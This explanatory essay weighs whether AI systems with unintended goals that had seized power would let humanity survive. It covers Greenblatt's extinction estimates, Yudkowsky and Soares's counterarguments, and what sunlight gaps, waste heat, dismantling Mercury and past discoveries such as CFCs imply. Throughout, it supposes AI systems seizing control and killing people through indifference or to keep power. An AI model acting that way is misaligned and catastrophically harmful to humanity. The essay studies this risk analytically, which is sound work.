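Ryan Greenblatt used this reasoning to estimate probabilities in his 2025 essay for Redwood Research. His estimates assume that AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend have already seized effectively all power. He thinks sparing people would then probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. By his estimate, the systems would lose well under a billionth of their long-run resources.

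The probability that people survive the expansion comes from a short calculation. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive fails to save them at 20 per cent:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

That is about 70 per cent. Greenblatt raises it slightly, partly because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the system has a much stronger motive to spare people and would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it, and partly because some systems may not aim to expand quickly. This leaves a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

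Greenblatt adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill people, and a 5 per cent chance because killing them helps it take or keep power. This brings his total estimate of the chance of extinction to about 25 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die anyway, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. The system in the nitrogen case takes the air after 600 years, so Greenblatt would count it as one that let humanity survive. The estimate therefore mostly covers the period when the system is building its industry, and doesn't tell us how likely people are to remain safe afterwards.

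Greenblatt describes three situations in which a small motive would not be enough:

- The system is impatient. Greenblatt has in mind one for which a month's delay costs more than a millionth of what it values, and even a discount rate of 0.0012 per cent a year would have that effect. But an impatient system may also have less reason to seize power, and more reason to accept a deal with people.
- Several AIs are racing each other and can't agree to slow down. A month matters little to all of them together, but the one that waits could lose most of its share to the others.
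- The system never gets around to it. Greenblatt observes that human organizations are bad at pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these would cost almost nothing.

The numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the essay as "pretty low-effort notes". Commenting on Soares's essay in 2023, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then at about a third, and later at perhaps 20 per cent. The 2025 figure for complete extinction alone is higher than that last estimate.

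The result depends mainly on the chance that the superintelligence has a small motive to spare people. A reader who commented on the Redwood Research essay accepted its reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 12 per cent and the rest of the first calculation is unchanged, the chance that people survive the expansion falls from 68 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Some of the intermediate outcomes may also be less likely than Greenblatt's figures suggest. If the oceans were about to boil, people would presumably fight back as hard as they could. They might win if the AI was still weak. Otherwise, the AI would have to kill them to end the resistance or take some care to disarm them without killing them. An AI that took such care would probably not then let billions die through neglect. This objection makes both very low and very high death tolls more likely,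 but gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### Leaving a gap for sunlight

Sunlight is a useful test of these prices because the geometry is simple. The Earth, with radius r, catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr². At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Yudkowsky's $77 is based on this figure. The figure is correct as the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, but collectors surrounding the Sun would need to leave a larger gap.

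If the Sun were a single point, a gap covering 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere would be enough at any distance. But the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches us from the whole side facing us. That light forms a tapering bundle, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as the Earth at the other. A collector anywhere inside the bundle casts some shade on the Earth.

Suppose the collectors orbit at Mercury's average distance, a. If R is the Sun's radius, the bundle's radius there is

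h = R(1 − a/d) + r(a/d).

Mercury is about 39 per cent as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which makes h about 429,000 kilometres. The gap covers

(h / 2a)² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere, or about 30,000 times the Earth's share of the light. If the system left only the smaller gap, people on Earth would see about one thirty-thousandth of the Sun's disc.

The gap also has to move. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun in 88 days and the Earth takes a year, so each collector would have to turn edge-on or steer aside whenever it crossed the bundle. A simpler design leaves a permanent empty band around the whole sphere, wide enough to let sunlight reach the Earth all year. The band takes up h/a of the sphere, or about 0.7 per cent.

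Most of the light that passes through either opening misses the Earth, and the system could catch it farther out. For the moving gap, the outer collectors would have to fill a circle around the Earth about 2.2 million kilometres in radius. The loss of light then falls back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the system has to build the extra collectors. (All of this ignores the heat that the inner collectors would radiate towards the Earth.)

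Depending on the design, the system gives up between 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light and 0.7 per cent of it, a difference of a factor of about 16 million. If it were willing to give up at most one millionth of its sunlight for people, they would freeze under the simplest design but survive under the one that gives up the least light. The system would have to care enough to look for that design.

Leaving Earth its sunlight would make almost no difference to a system that planned to settle other galaxies. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so even the whole Sun is at most about 10⁻²¹ of the total. This is why Christiano and Greenblatt focus on delay. The light would matter much more to a system that cared only about the solar system, or to one that needed as much power as possible in its first few decades.

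### Doubts about the small motive

Yudkowsky's main reply is the example of Arnault, who could easily afford to give a stranger $77 but doesn't want to. Even if Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

This is a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system is enough to protect us, but a weaker one to Christiano, who doesn't rely on size alone. An AI that people built and trained on their own writing also has a closer connection to them than to a random cause.

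Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy their sunlight. Wanting a biscuit wouldn't be enough to make Arnault pay $77 for one, because other people sell them for less. Soares makes a similar point about horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Their numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented, and the remaining ones exist because some people like horses. A sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in a human body into something it would rather trade with.

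Answering Christiano in the comments, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but said it might replace the existing people with a version it liked better. Soares compares this to humans who decide to preserve nature and then alter it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. Soares doesn't count being replaced in this way as survival, and thinks that making an AI care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good values.

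One commenter asked why language models that seem to care about people aren't evidence against this. Soares replied that a model can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. Even if it did care, it might care about things that usually accompany human welfare, and a much more capable system could get those things without the welfare. Another commenter objected that developers train these models further to favour certain kinds of text, so they no longer merely predict text. Neither side had a test to distinguish real concern from a close substitute in a system far more capable than people.

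Christiano and Greenblatt don't rely entirely on the AI's own feelings. Greenblatt thinks others, such as aliens the AI meets later, might pay it to keep people alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, but says this isn't what most people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another entry in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats such survival scenarios as niche possibilities and calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". The entry gives no calculation comparable to Greenblatt's.

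### What a discovery would have to change

All of these estimates are for projects that people already know about. Suppose a system would give up one millionth of its resources to keep people alive, and sparing them takes one billionth. To change the outcome, a discovery would have to increase the resources needed to spare them a thousandfold. Sparing people would then set the system back as much as a delay of 5,000 years, instead of five.

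The margin depends on how strongly the system is motivated to spare people. If it would give up a thousandth of its resources, the share needed to spare people would have to rise a millionfold to outweigh that motive. If it would give up only one part in 100 million, a tenfold rise would be enough. Greenblatt's estimates include a 30 per cent chance of a motive worth more than a thousandth, but don't otherwise cover how likely each of these strengths is.

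If a system is patient and can leave the solar system, a new use for an ordinary material is unlikely to multiply its losses from sparing people by a thousand. In the nitrogen case, Venus has nearly three times as much nitrogen in its atmosphere as the Earth does, and other stars have planets too. If the system spent a hundred years fetching nitrogen from somewhere else, it would lose about one part in 50 million of its reachable resources, which is a fiftieth of the millionth it would give up for people. For it to lose a millionth by leaving the Earth's materials alone, the Earth would have to contain about a millionth of the reachable supply of something that everything the system values depends on.

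The nitrogen case therefore works only if the system is strictly indifferent to people, impatient, or confined to the solar system. If it could use only Venus and the Earth, our air would hold about a quarter of its nitrogen supply, and a system willing to give up only a millionth of that supply to spare people would still take our air.

Some other kinds of discovery could raise the price enough even for a patient system:

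- **A project that can't leave anyone out.** Suppose the system finds a way to improve all its computers by changing the physical conditions everywhere it operates, and people can't live in those conditions anywhere. An improvement of two parts in a million would be enough, because refusing it would cost more than the system is willing to pay. If it could leave out the solar system, however, the price would drop to almost nothing, even if the improvement were enormous.
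- **A reason to hurry.** The system might detect another civilization expanding towards the same galaxies. If each year of delay then cost one part in 5 million instead of one in 5 billion, a five-year delay would cost a millionth.
- **A danger from people.** The system might find one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, and realize that a few people with ordinary equipment could destroy everything it had built. If keeping people alive raised the chance of this by more than one in a million, it would cost more than the motive is worth. Shulman's guards might bring the risk back down, provided they knew what to look for.

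A discovery could also make the system so much richer that a small motive to spare people no longer matters. This depends on whether the system is willing to give up a fixed amount or a fixed share of what it has. Suppose it would give up what it can currently get from one galaxy to save humanity. Waiting loses it about three galaxies a year, so it would wait about four months. If it then learned to get a thousand times as much from every galaxy, it would wait only about three hours. A system willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had would still wait five years.

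This kind of discovery worries people less than a strange new property of matter would, but it seems more likely. Ordinary progress in computing might be enough to produce it, and the system wouldn't need anything from the Earth in particular. Greenblatt describes a small motive to spare people as a willingness to give up a share of resources, so the argument that sparing them would take little is weaker if an AI cares about absolute amounts.

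### Moving people out of the way

If a new project made the Earth uninhabitable, the system might still need few resources to keep people alive, because it could move them. It would only need enough resources for the least demanding way of sparing people, so a discovery that ruled out only one way wouldn't necessarily change the outcome.

Greenblatt lists several ways, from the most expensive to the cheapest. The system could preserve the Earth, which would probably cost less than a billionth of its resources. It could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. Or it could scan their brains and run them as software, perhaps for about a trillionth. (Greenblatt counts this last option as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection.)

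Energy would not be a major obstacle to moving people off the planet. If each of eight billion people needed ten tonnes of shelter and supplies, lifting all of it out of the Earth's gravity would take at least 5 × 10²¹ joules. The Earth absorbs about that much energy from sunlight in half a day, and its living things store about four times as much.

Time could be a bigger problem. To shelter everyone within a month, the system would have to house about 270 million people a day, and many might refuse to go. It could build the shelters first and gather people later, slowing its other work only when that work began to endanger them. But if it wanted only the species to survive, it could save a few thousand people and let billions die.

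Shelters would also leave people dependent on the system for air, food and repairs. But they might make people easier to protect from later discoveries, because the system could move a habitat away from a dangerous project more easily than a planet. If sparing people took a billionth of the system's resources each time, a system willing to give up a millionth would reach its limit after a thousand separate projects. Moving people once to a distant star might protect them from all of those projects.

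None of this helps if the system doesn't know that a project is dangerous. A small motive would still give it a reason to check, and a millionth of a superintelligence's resources could support a great deal of checking. But it would have to check each new project before starting it, for as long as it made discoveries. Such checking is the kind of small, unrelated task that Greenblatt thinks human organizations tend to neglect.

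## The case that known physics leaves little room for surprise

How much checking a superintelligence would have to do depends on how many harmful discoveries remain. Some people expect very few. They argue that physicists already know the laws governing ordinary matter, so even an indifferent system would soon stop finding anything surprising.

### What chemistry excludes

No chemist, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines whether it is lead or gold, and chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons outside the nucleus. Chemical and nuclear reactions also involve very different energies. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), while fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases about 18 million electronvolts.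 We can therefore reject any chemical recipe for turning lead into gold without examining its details.

A similar limit applies to explosives, including those nobody has invented. Breaking every bond in a kilogram of diamond takes about 58 million joules. Even if a compound could release that much energy per kilogram, more than ten times as much as TNT, a one-kilotonne explosion would need about 70 tonnes of it. So no chemical explosive could create the world Bostrom imagines, in which anyone can destroy a city with materials they can carry.

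This limit doesn't cover things that get their energy from their surroundings. A small spark would be enough to ignite Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand, and mirror bacteria would feed themselves as they spread.

### Carroll's argument that everyday physics is complete

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) makes the much broader claim that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life. He means the laws governing the particles and forces that make up people, planets and machines. A single theory, the Core Theory, covers all of them by combining the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, though it doesn't apply where gravity is extremely strong. Carroll doesn't think physics is nearly finished, or that these laws explain much about psychology or economics.

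The argument has five steps:

1. At low energies, nature follows an effective field theory. Such a theory treats particles as vibrations of fields, and it is accurate below a certain energy whatever happens above it.
2. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, and it agrees with every experiment on everyday conditions.
3. It could be wrong about those conditions in only two ways. The known fields could behave differently from how physicists think, or there could be additional fields.
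4. Any important difference in the known fields would violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments leave little room for one.
5. Any additional fields would have particles too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter.

Experiments have tested the theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. Carroll sets the upper limit of everyday life at 10⁹ electronvolts, which is high enough to include the nuclear reactions inside the Sun. The limit applies to each particle, not to the whole object, so a planet-sized machine made of ordinary matter falls within it just as a teaspoon does.

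The evidence for step 5 comes from particle colliders. A collision between an electron and its antiparticle can create an unknown particle if that particle can interact with electrons. Physicists at CERN used such collisions to count the kinds of light, weakly interacting particle. They got 2.984 ± 0.008, which the three known kinds of neutrino fully account for. Any other light particle must therefore interact even more weakly than a neutrino. About 10²¹ neutrinos pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom in their body.

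Experiments also limit how strong an unknown force could be. One with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity, and the gravity between human-sized objects is too weak for anyone to notice.

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computer science blog, objects that leading thinkers in many periods would have made the same claim. The ancient Greeks probably believed they understood everyday physics, and so did physicists after Newton. Carroll replies that Newton's law of gravity didn't indicate where it would fail. It could have failed at high speeds or where gravity was very weak, and people could find out only by measuring. An effective field theory specifies the energy below which it should hold, even in situations nobody has tested.

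That reply works only if the general assumptions behind such theories are correct. One of them is locality, which implies that the force an object exerts is the sum of the forces from its parts. Carroll mentions a possible exception, a force that certain particles produce when they form a brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. He knows of no careful study of this possibility and sees little reason for one. A superintelligence would build many arrangements of matter that have never existed, so it would be more likely than people to find such a force if one exists, but there is no evidence that one does.

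According to Carroll, the last discovery in fundamental physics that engineers put to use was arguably the pion, a particle found in 1947. Technology has since advanced through better ways of manipulating known particles. Undiscovered particles either barely interact with matter or need a multi-billion-dollar accelerator to produce and then decay almost instantly. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who gave the Core Theory its name, agrees that it will survive future discoveries. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), he writes that its equations have passed tests far more extreme than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

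A superintelligence with the industry of a whole solar system could build much larger accelerators than ours. Carroll's argument doesn't cover what it might find at the higher energies they would reach, although cosmic rays already cause collisions at those energies.

### What the silent sky suggests

We see no alien engineering, which is weak evidence against some extreme technologies. If faster-than-light travel were possible, travellers from a much larger part of the universe could have reached us by now.

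*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how many galaxies could have sent probes here without new physics. At half the speed of light, probes that left a billion years ago could have come from about 260,000 galaxies, and probes that left five billion years ago from 77 million.

How much we can infer from the silence depends on how often civilizations arise, which nobody knows. Suppose each galaxy has a one-in-a-billion chance of having produced a civilization that sends out probes. With 77 million galaxies in range, the chance that no probes reach us is 93 per cent. If faster travel put all 170 billion bright galaxies in the visible universe within range, that chance would fall to about 1 in 10⁷⁴, and the empty sky would be overwhelming evidence against such travel. But if the chance per galaxy is one in 10¹⁵, we should expect an empty sky with or without faster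 travel.

The silence is also evidence against technologies that need no new physics. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilization like ours could eventually send probes to every galaxy it could reach, so they find the silence puzzling. If we take it as a sign that powerful engineering is impossible, we have to explain what is wrong with Armstrong and Sandberg's designs. We could instead conclude that civilizations are rare, but then the silence doesn't show us anything about what engineering can do.

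Many harmful discoveries would, in any case, have effects that we couldn't see from Earth. If machines stripped the air from a planet in another galaxy, no telescope here would detect it.

### Slow experiments

A superintelligence can't learn everything by thinking. To find out how a new alloy ages over ten years, it may have to wait ten years, and to test an idea about very high energies, it first has to build an accelerator. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician John Sotos argues that carrying out plans also takes time. Even a machine that became superintelligent within minutes would have to wait for the physical things its plan required, such as radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, and people could use that time to stop it.

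The slowness of experiments is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would transform the world in an afternoon. It is much less reassuring over centuries, because slow experiments still eventually produce results. If the system could make every useful discovery in its first year, people who survived that year would have little to fear afterward. Slow experiments spread discoveries out, so some harmful ones could come after a long quiet period, as in the nitrogen case.

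### Why it would rarely need the Earth's own stock

Suppose the system learns that a compound in a rainforest plant is extremely useful. Once it knows the molecule's structure, it can make as much as it needs without the rainforest, using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and other common elements that are plentiful elsewhere in the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that even humans will eventually be able to copy anything that nature produces.

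Building the compound elsewhere could also take less energy than fetching it from Earth. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 62 million joules, slightly more than breaking every bond in a kilogram of diamond. A factory in space that needed carbon compounds could take apart a carbon-rich asteroid molecule by molecule for about the same energy per kilogram.

The argument is weaker for elements, since chemistry can't make one element, such as nitrogen, out of others. A system that needed a lot of one element would have to find it somewhere, but no element is known to exist only on Earth.

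One of the two main exceptions is information that evolution has accumulated. A system couldn't easily calculate the structure of a genome or a brain from the laws of physics, so it might have to study living things. However, it would need only one copy of the information. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in a human brain would take about 100 terabytes, and DNA can store about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, about seven kilograms of DNA could hold such records for all eight billion people. Unless its method of reading brains destroyed them, a system that wanted this information would have a reason to keep people alive, but only until it had finished copying the information.

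The other exception is a place that has unusual conditions or is useful because it is nearby. The oceans contain deuterium, which could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that this deuterium holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the Earth's coal, oil, gas and uranium. It would last 25 billion years at the world's current rate of energy use. The Sun emits that much energy in about eleven and a half hours.

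A system that already collects the Sun's output would gain little from using the oceans as fuel, but for a system whose factories are still on Earth, they might be the best fuel available. The substitution argument is therefore strongest for a system that has already moved most of its industry into space, when it could also most easily spare people.

### How many designs the known laws allow

Chemists can know the laws of chemistry without knowing every molecule those laws permit. CAS, an organization that catalogues chemicals, lists over 290 million substances. Chemists often compare what they know with the number of possible "drug-like" molecules, which are small carbon-based molecules that might work as medicines and usually weigh no more than about 500 hydrogen atoms.

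*Molpher*, a 2014 paper on software for exploring molecules, reports estimates from 100 million to 10¹⁰⁰ for the number of possible compounds. One of the lower figures, 3.4 billion, came from extrapolating the growth of chemical databases, so it may reflect chemists' activity more than the number of compounds that could exist. *The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) compares two common estimates for drug-like molecules. A 1996 estimate of 10⁶⁰ counted structures with up to 30 atoms, ignoring hydrogen. A 2013 estimate of 10³³ started from a computer-generated list of molecules with up to 17 atoms and extrapolated to 36. *Elucidating the Size of Chemical Space with Assembly Theory* (2026), which classifies molecules by how many steps it takes to assemble them, arrives at 10¹¹⁷.

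| Estimate | Share that CAS could have listed, at most | Weight of one molecule of each, at the maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 in 10²⁵ | 830,000 tonnes |
| 10⁶⁰ | 3 in 10⁵² | 400,000 Suns |
| 10¹¹⁷ | 3 in 10¹⁰⁹ | far more than the visible universe |

The estimates differ by 84 orders of magnitude, but even the lowest one in the table leaves nearly all molecules undiscovered. As the last column shows, a superintelligence could make a sample of every molecule if the total is 10³³. If the total is 10⁶⁰, the solar system doesn't contain enough matter to make one molecule of each, so even a superintelligence would have to choose which ones to investigate, and it might still be finding useful ones after a million years.

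Chemists haven't even listed all the simplest cases. *Complete Computational Exploration of Eight-Carbon Hydrocarbon Chemical Space* describes a computer search for stable molecules containing only hydrogen and up to eight carbon atoms. It found more than 16 times as many as an earlier list of 1,966. Less than 44 per cent of them were in PubChem, a large public database. (A molecule that is stable in a calculation may still be very hard to make.)

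So far, AI has been better at proposing molecules than at predicting what they will do. *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence* describes using AI to sample a set of about a trillion possible molecules. An earlier set in the same series had 166 billion. *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, reports that researchers can list billions of compounds and have made and tested millions, but regulators have approved only a tiny fraction as drugs.

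These large numbers don't prove that there is anything dangerous to find. Similar molecules often behave in similar ways, and all obey the same limits on energy. Most of the 10⁶⁰ molecules would probably be useless. But the system would look for the most useful design it could find, and we might learn little about that design by searching typical molecules. The number of possible alloys, crystals and machines is even larger.

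### The heat from ordinary industry

People also know of engineering that would kill them and requires no new discovery. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Heat from fuel, such as uranium or the deuterium in seawater, adds to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that this extra heat could rival sunlight within two centuries if energy use kept growing at the same rate.

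Sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts to the Earth. The planet reflects 30 per cent of this and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. To keep a steady temperature, it has to radiate the same amount back into space. The power that a warm surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the extra heat H that would warm the Earth by ΔT is

H = A[(1 + ΔT/T₀)⁴ − 1],

where A is the sunlight absorbed and T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C). This is a rearranged form of an equation in Balbi and Lingam (2024), *Waste Heat and Habitability*. For ten degrees of warming, the bracket comes to 0.146 and H to about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts.

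Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Ten degrees of warming would therefore take about 900 times as much power, or just under ten doublings. The table repeats this calculation for other temperatures, with effects taken mostly from Balbi and Lingam. The last two columns are based on energy use growing at 2.14 per cent a year, its average rate since 1964, or at 15 per cent a year.

| Warming | Likely effect | Doublings of energy use | Years at 2.14% | Years at 15% |
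|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9.0 | 290 | 42 |
| 10 °C | heat stress in many species | 9.8 | 320 | 45 |
| 12 °C | large areas too hot for people | 10.1 | 330 | 47 |
| 42 °C | the Earth begins to lose its water to space | 12.1 | 390 | 56 |
| 85 °C | water boils at the surface | 13.4 | 430 | 62 |

At the faster rate, only twenty years separate the first row from the last. People who noticed the first effects would have little time to respond, even if they could.

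The real warming would probably be greater, because the calculation leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. When Balbi and Lingam tested their equation on the waste heat that one study forecast for industrial regions in 2100, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in detailed climate simulations. But solar panels on the ground add less than a third as much heat as fuel does for the same amount of power, because they use sunlight that has already reached the Earth.

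The growth rate is the most doubtful part. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, use 15 per cent a year because electricity use by AI has grown about that fast in recent years. At that rate, they calculate, the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. Their result differs from the table mostly because they ignore the greenhouse effect. But AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and nobody has shown that total energy use could grow at this rate for decades. A superintelligence might make energy use grow much faster by controlling machines that build more machines.

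An indifferent system would keep building power stations until the heat from another one would harm its own work more than the extra power would help. Machines can be built to run at temperatures that would kill people, so the system would have no reason to stop at ten degrees.

### Taking Mercury apart

To use much more energy than this, the system would have to move into space. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to use the planet Mercury as raw material for a Dyson swarm, a version of the Dyson sphere made of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build one day.

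Machines on Mercury dig up rock and metal, turn them into thin mirrors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The mirrors collect energy and beam it back to Mercury, where it powers more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into power that the machines on Mercury can use.
- Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
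- A tenth of the power goes into launching material. The rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Processing the material and putting the collectors in place takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for making collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The plan also needs full automation, but no new physics. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that in 1980 NASA had a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon.

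Someone on Earth who watched only the amount of sunlight would notice the project very late. Under these assumptions, the area of collectors nearly triples each year once growth becomes steady. Halfway through the schedule, less than a millionth of Mercury has gone. Because each collector takes five years to reach its place, those already working when the last of Mercury disappears would block less than 1 per cent of the Sun's light. The rest would arrive over the next five years, more than four fifths of them in the last two. When the Earth had lost 10 per cent of its sunlight, it would be on course to cool by about 7 degrees, and less than three years later it would be almost completely dark.

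People with telescopes could notice the mining much earlier. The system could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, but it would not if it were indifferent to people.

The schedule is probably too fast. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critical essay, points out that the launch machinery would melt. Sending the Sun's entire output to Mercury would heat the surface to about 97,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. The maximum allowable surface temperature limits how much waste heat Mercury can radiate, and therefore how fast the machines can work. If they waste as much energy as they use for lifting, disassembling the planet would take at least 50 years at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 and over 13,000 years at 1,000.

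However, the swarm doesn't need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures would allow mirrors half a millimetre thick, but the two expect the design to use film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. Even if the frame weighed nine times as much as the film, the system would need only a fiftieth of Mercury. At 2,000 kelvin, lifting that much material would take about 28 years. The essay's objection is strong against dismantling Mercury in three decades but much weaker against blocking the Sun in that time.

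### Which surprises remain possible

Physicists have strong grounds to rule out new laws that would noticeably affect ordinary matter under ordinary conditions. But a substance can still have an undiscovered property that follows from laws we already know. The lithium reaction that more than doubled the yield at Castle Bravo involved energies far below Carroll's limit of 10⁹ electronvolts. Physicists now have equations that cover it, but as Wilczek concedes in *Future Summary*, an earlier lecture, they can deduce numerical results directly from the fundamental laws only in special, simple cases. In most other cases they need approximations or experiments, and either can miss something.

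Physicists can rule out new designs only in broad classes, such as machines that create energy or chemical factories that make gold from lead. The nitrogen computer isn't in any class they know how to rule out, so they would need to know how it worked before they could say whether it was possible.

Side effects are the hardest to exclude, because someone has to think of each one before calculating it. A limit on total energy use can help exclude some of them. Industry that added less than 1 per cent to the heat the Earth absorbs would directly warm it by at most about 0.7 degrees before feedbacks, whatever machines it used. But the limit covers only this direct heating. According to Balbi and Lingam, the waste heat from all the energy people use today comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7, so an engineer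 in 1800 who correctly calculated the heat from burning coal but overlooked the carbon dioxide would have missed nearly all the warming.

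## What past discoveries show

Physicists can't exclude every harmful design or side effect, but that doesn't show how often they turn up. The direct evidence for that comes from history. People have found uses for living things they used to ignore, learned the effects of a popular product decades late, and confidently ruled out things that then happened.

### A crab and a tree

Horseshoe crabs have lived in shallow seas for more than 400 million years. In 1956 the American medical researcher Frederick Bang reported that certain bacteria make their blood clot. Bang and a colleague, Jack Levin, turned this into a test for endotoxin, a bacterial poison that survives sterilization and can kill a patient if injected. Drug companies had been testing for it by injecting rabbits and checking them for fever. In 1977 US regulators began to accept the crab test instead, and it became the standard test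 for injectable drugs.

Workers catch the crabs along the Atlantic coast of the United States, drain up to about a third of their blood and put them back in the sea. By the early 2020s they were bleeding around a million crabs a year. Fisheries officials assume that about 15 per cent die, or about 150,000 a year.

People had uses for the crabs before this. From the 1850s to the 1920s, people ground up more than a million a year for fertilizer and animal feed, and in the 1990s fishing crews took even more as bait for eels and whelks. The bait harvest also harmed red knots, which stop in Delaware Bay to eat horseshoe crab eggs on their way to the Arctic, though the crews had no interest in using or harming the birds. The number of red knots there fell from about 90,000 in the 1980s to about 15,000 two decades later.

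The Pacific yew fits the argument more closely. Loggers in the north-western United States treated this small, slow-growing tree as a weed and burned it with the waste wood. In 1962 a government botanist collected some of its bark for a programme testing plants for cancer drugs. Chemists isolated the active compound, taxol, and published its structure in 1971. Regulators approved the drug for ovarian cancer in 1992. Stripping the bark kills the tree. A mature tree yields about three kilograms of bark, which contains roughly one dose, and a kilogram of taxol took around 3,000 trees.

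Researchers found a substitute in both cases. Taxol's manufacturer switched to making the drug from a related compound in other yews' needles, which grow back, and had stopped buying the bark by about 1994. Researchers in Singapore copied the gene for the crab protein that detects endotoxin, and in 2003 a company began selling a version of the test made without crabs. This supports the view that an advanced user soon stops needing the original source.

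The support is weaker than it first appears. The crab-free test was on sale for over twenty years before the organization that sets American drug standards made it an official method in 2025. During that time, the number of crabs bled each year more than doubled. A superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for a standards committee, but committees didn't cause the delay in making taxol without yews. Chemists knew taxol's structure for 23 years before anyone built the molecule from simple ingredients, and that method took about forty steps and produced too little to sell. Manufacturers still start from yew needles or yew cells. Collectors have since stripped so many Himalayan yews for taxol that conservationists list those trees as endangered.

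How much of a source survives therefore depends on how fast the user consumes it and how long it takes to find a substitute. The yew survived partly because the manufacturer could see that it would run out of trees. An indifferent system would have the same reason to look for a substitute if its source were scarce, but if it were using an atmosphere that would last for centuries, it would have little reason to look until most of the air was gone.

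### The refrigerant that destroyed ozone

Early refrigerators used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, looked for a safer gas and chose one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. At a chemists' meeting in 1930 he inhaled a lungful and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

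He was right on both points. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which made them useful in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. By 1974 factories were producing about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds.

Almost all of this eventually escaped into the air, and for decades nobody asked what happened to it there. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, using a very sensitive detector he had invented, found traces of a CFC everywhere he sampled the air over the Atlantic. He was interested in using the gas to track winds. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

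Two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, took up the question of where the gas would end up. They realized that nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove it, so it would drift up over years into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light would break it apart and release chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of the Sun's ultraviolet light:

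Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine, so one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before something else captures it. Molina and Rowland published this warning in June 1974, 46 years after Midgley's choice. CFCs could reach the ozone because they were stable, which was also why they were safe in a kitchen.

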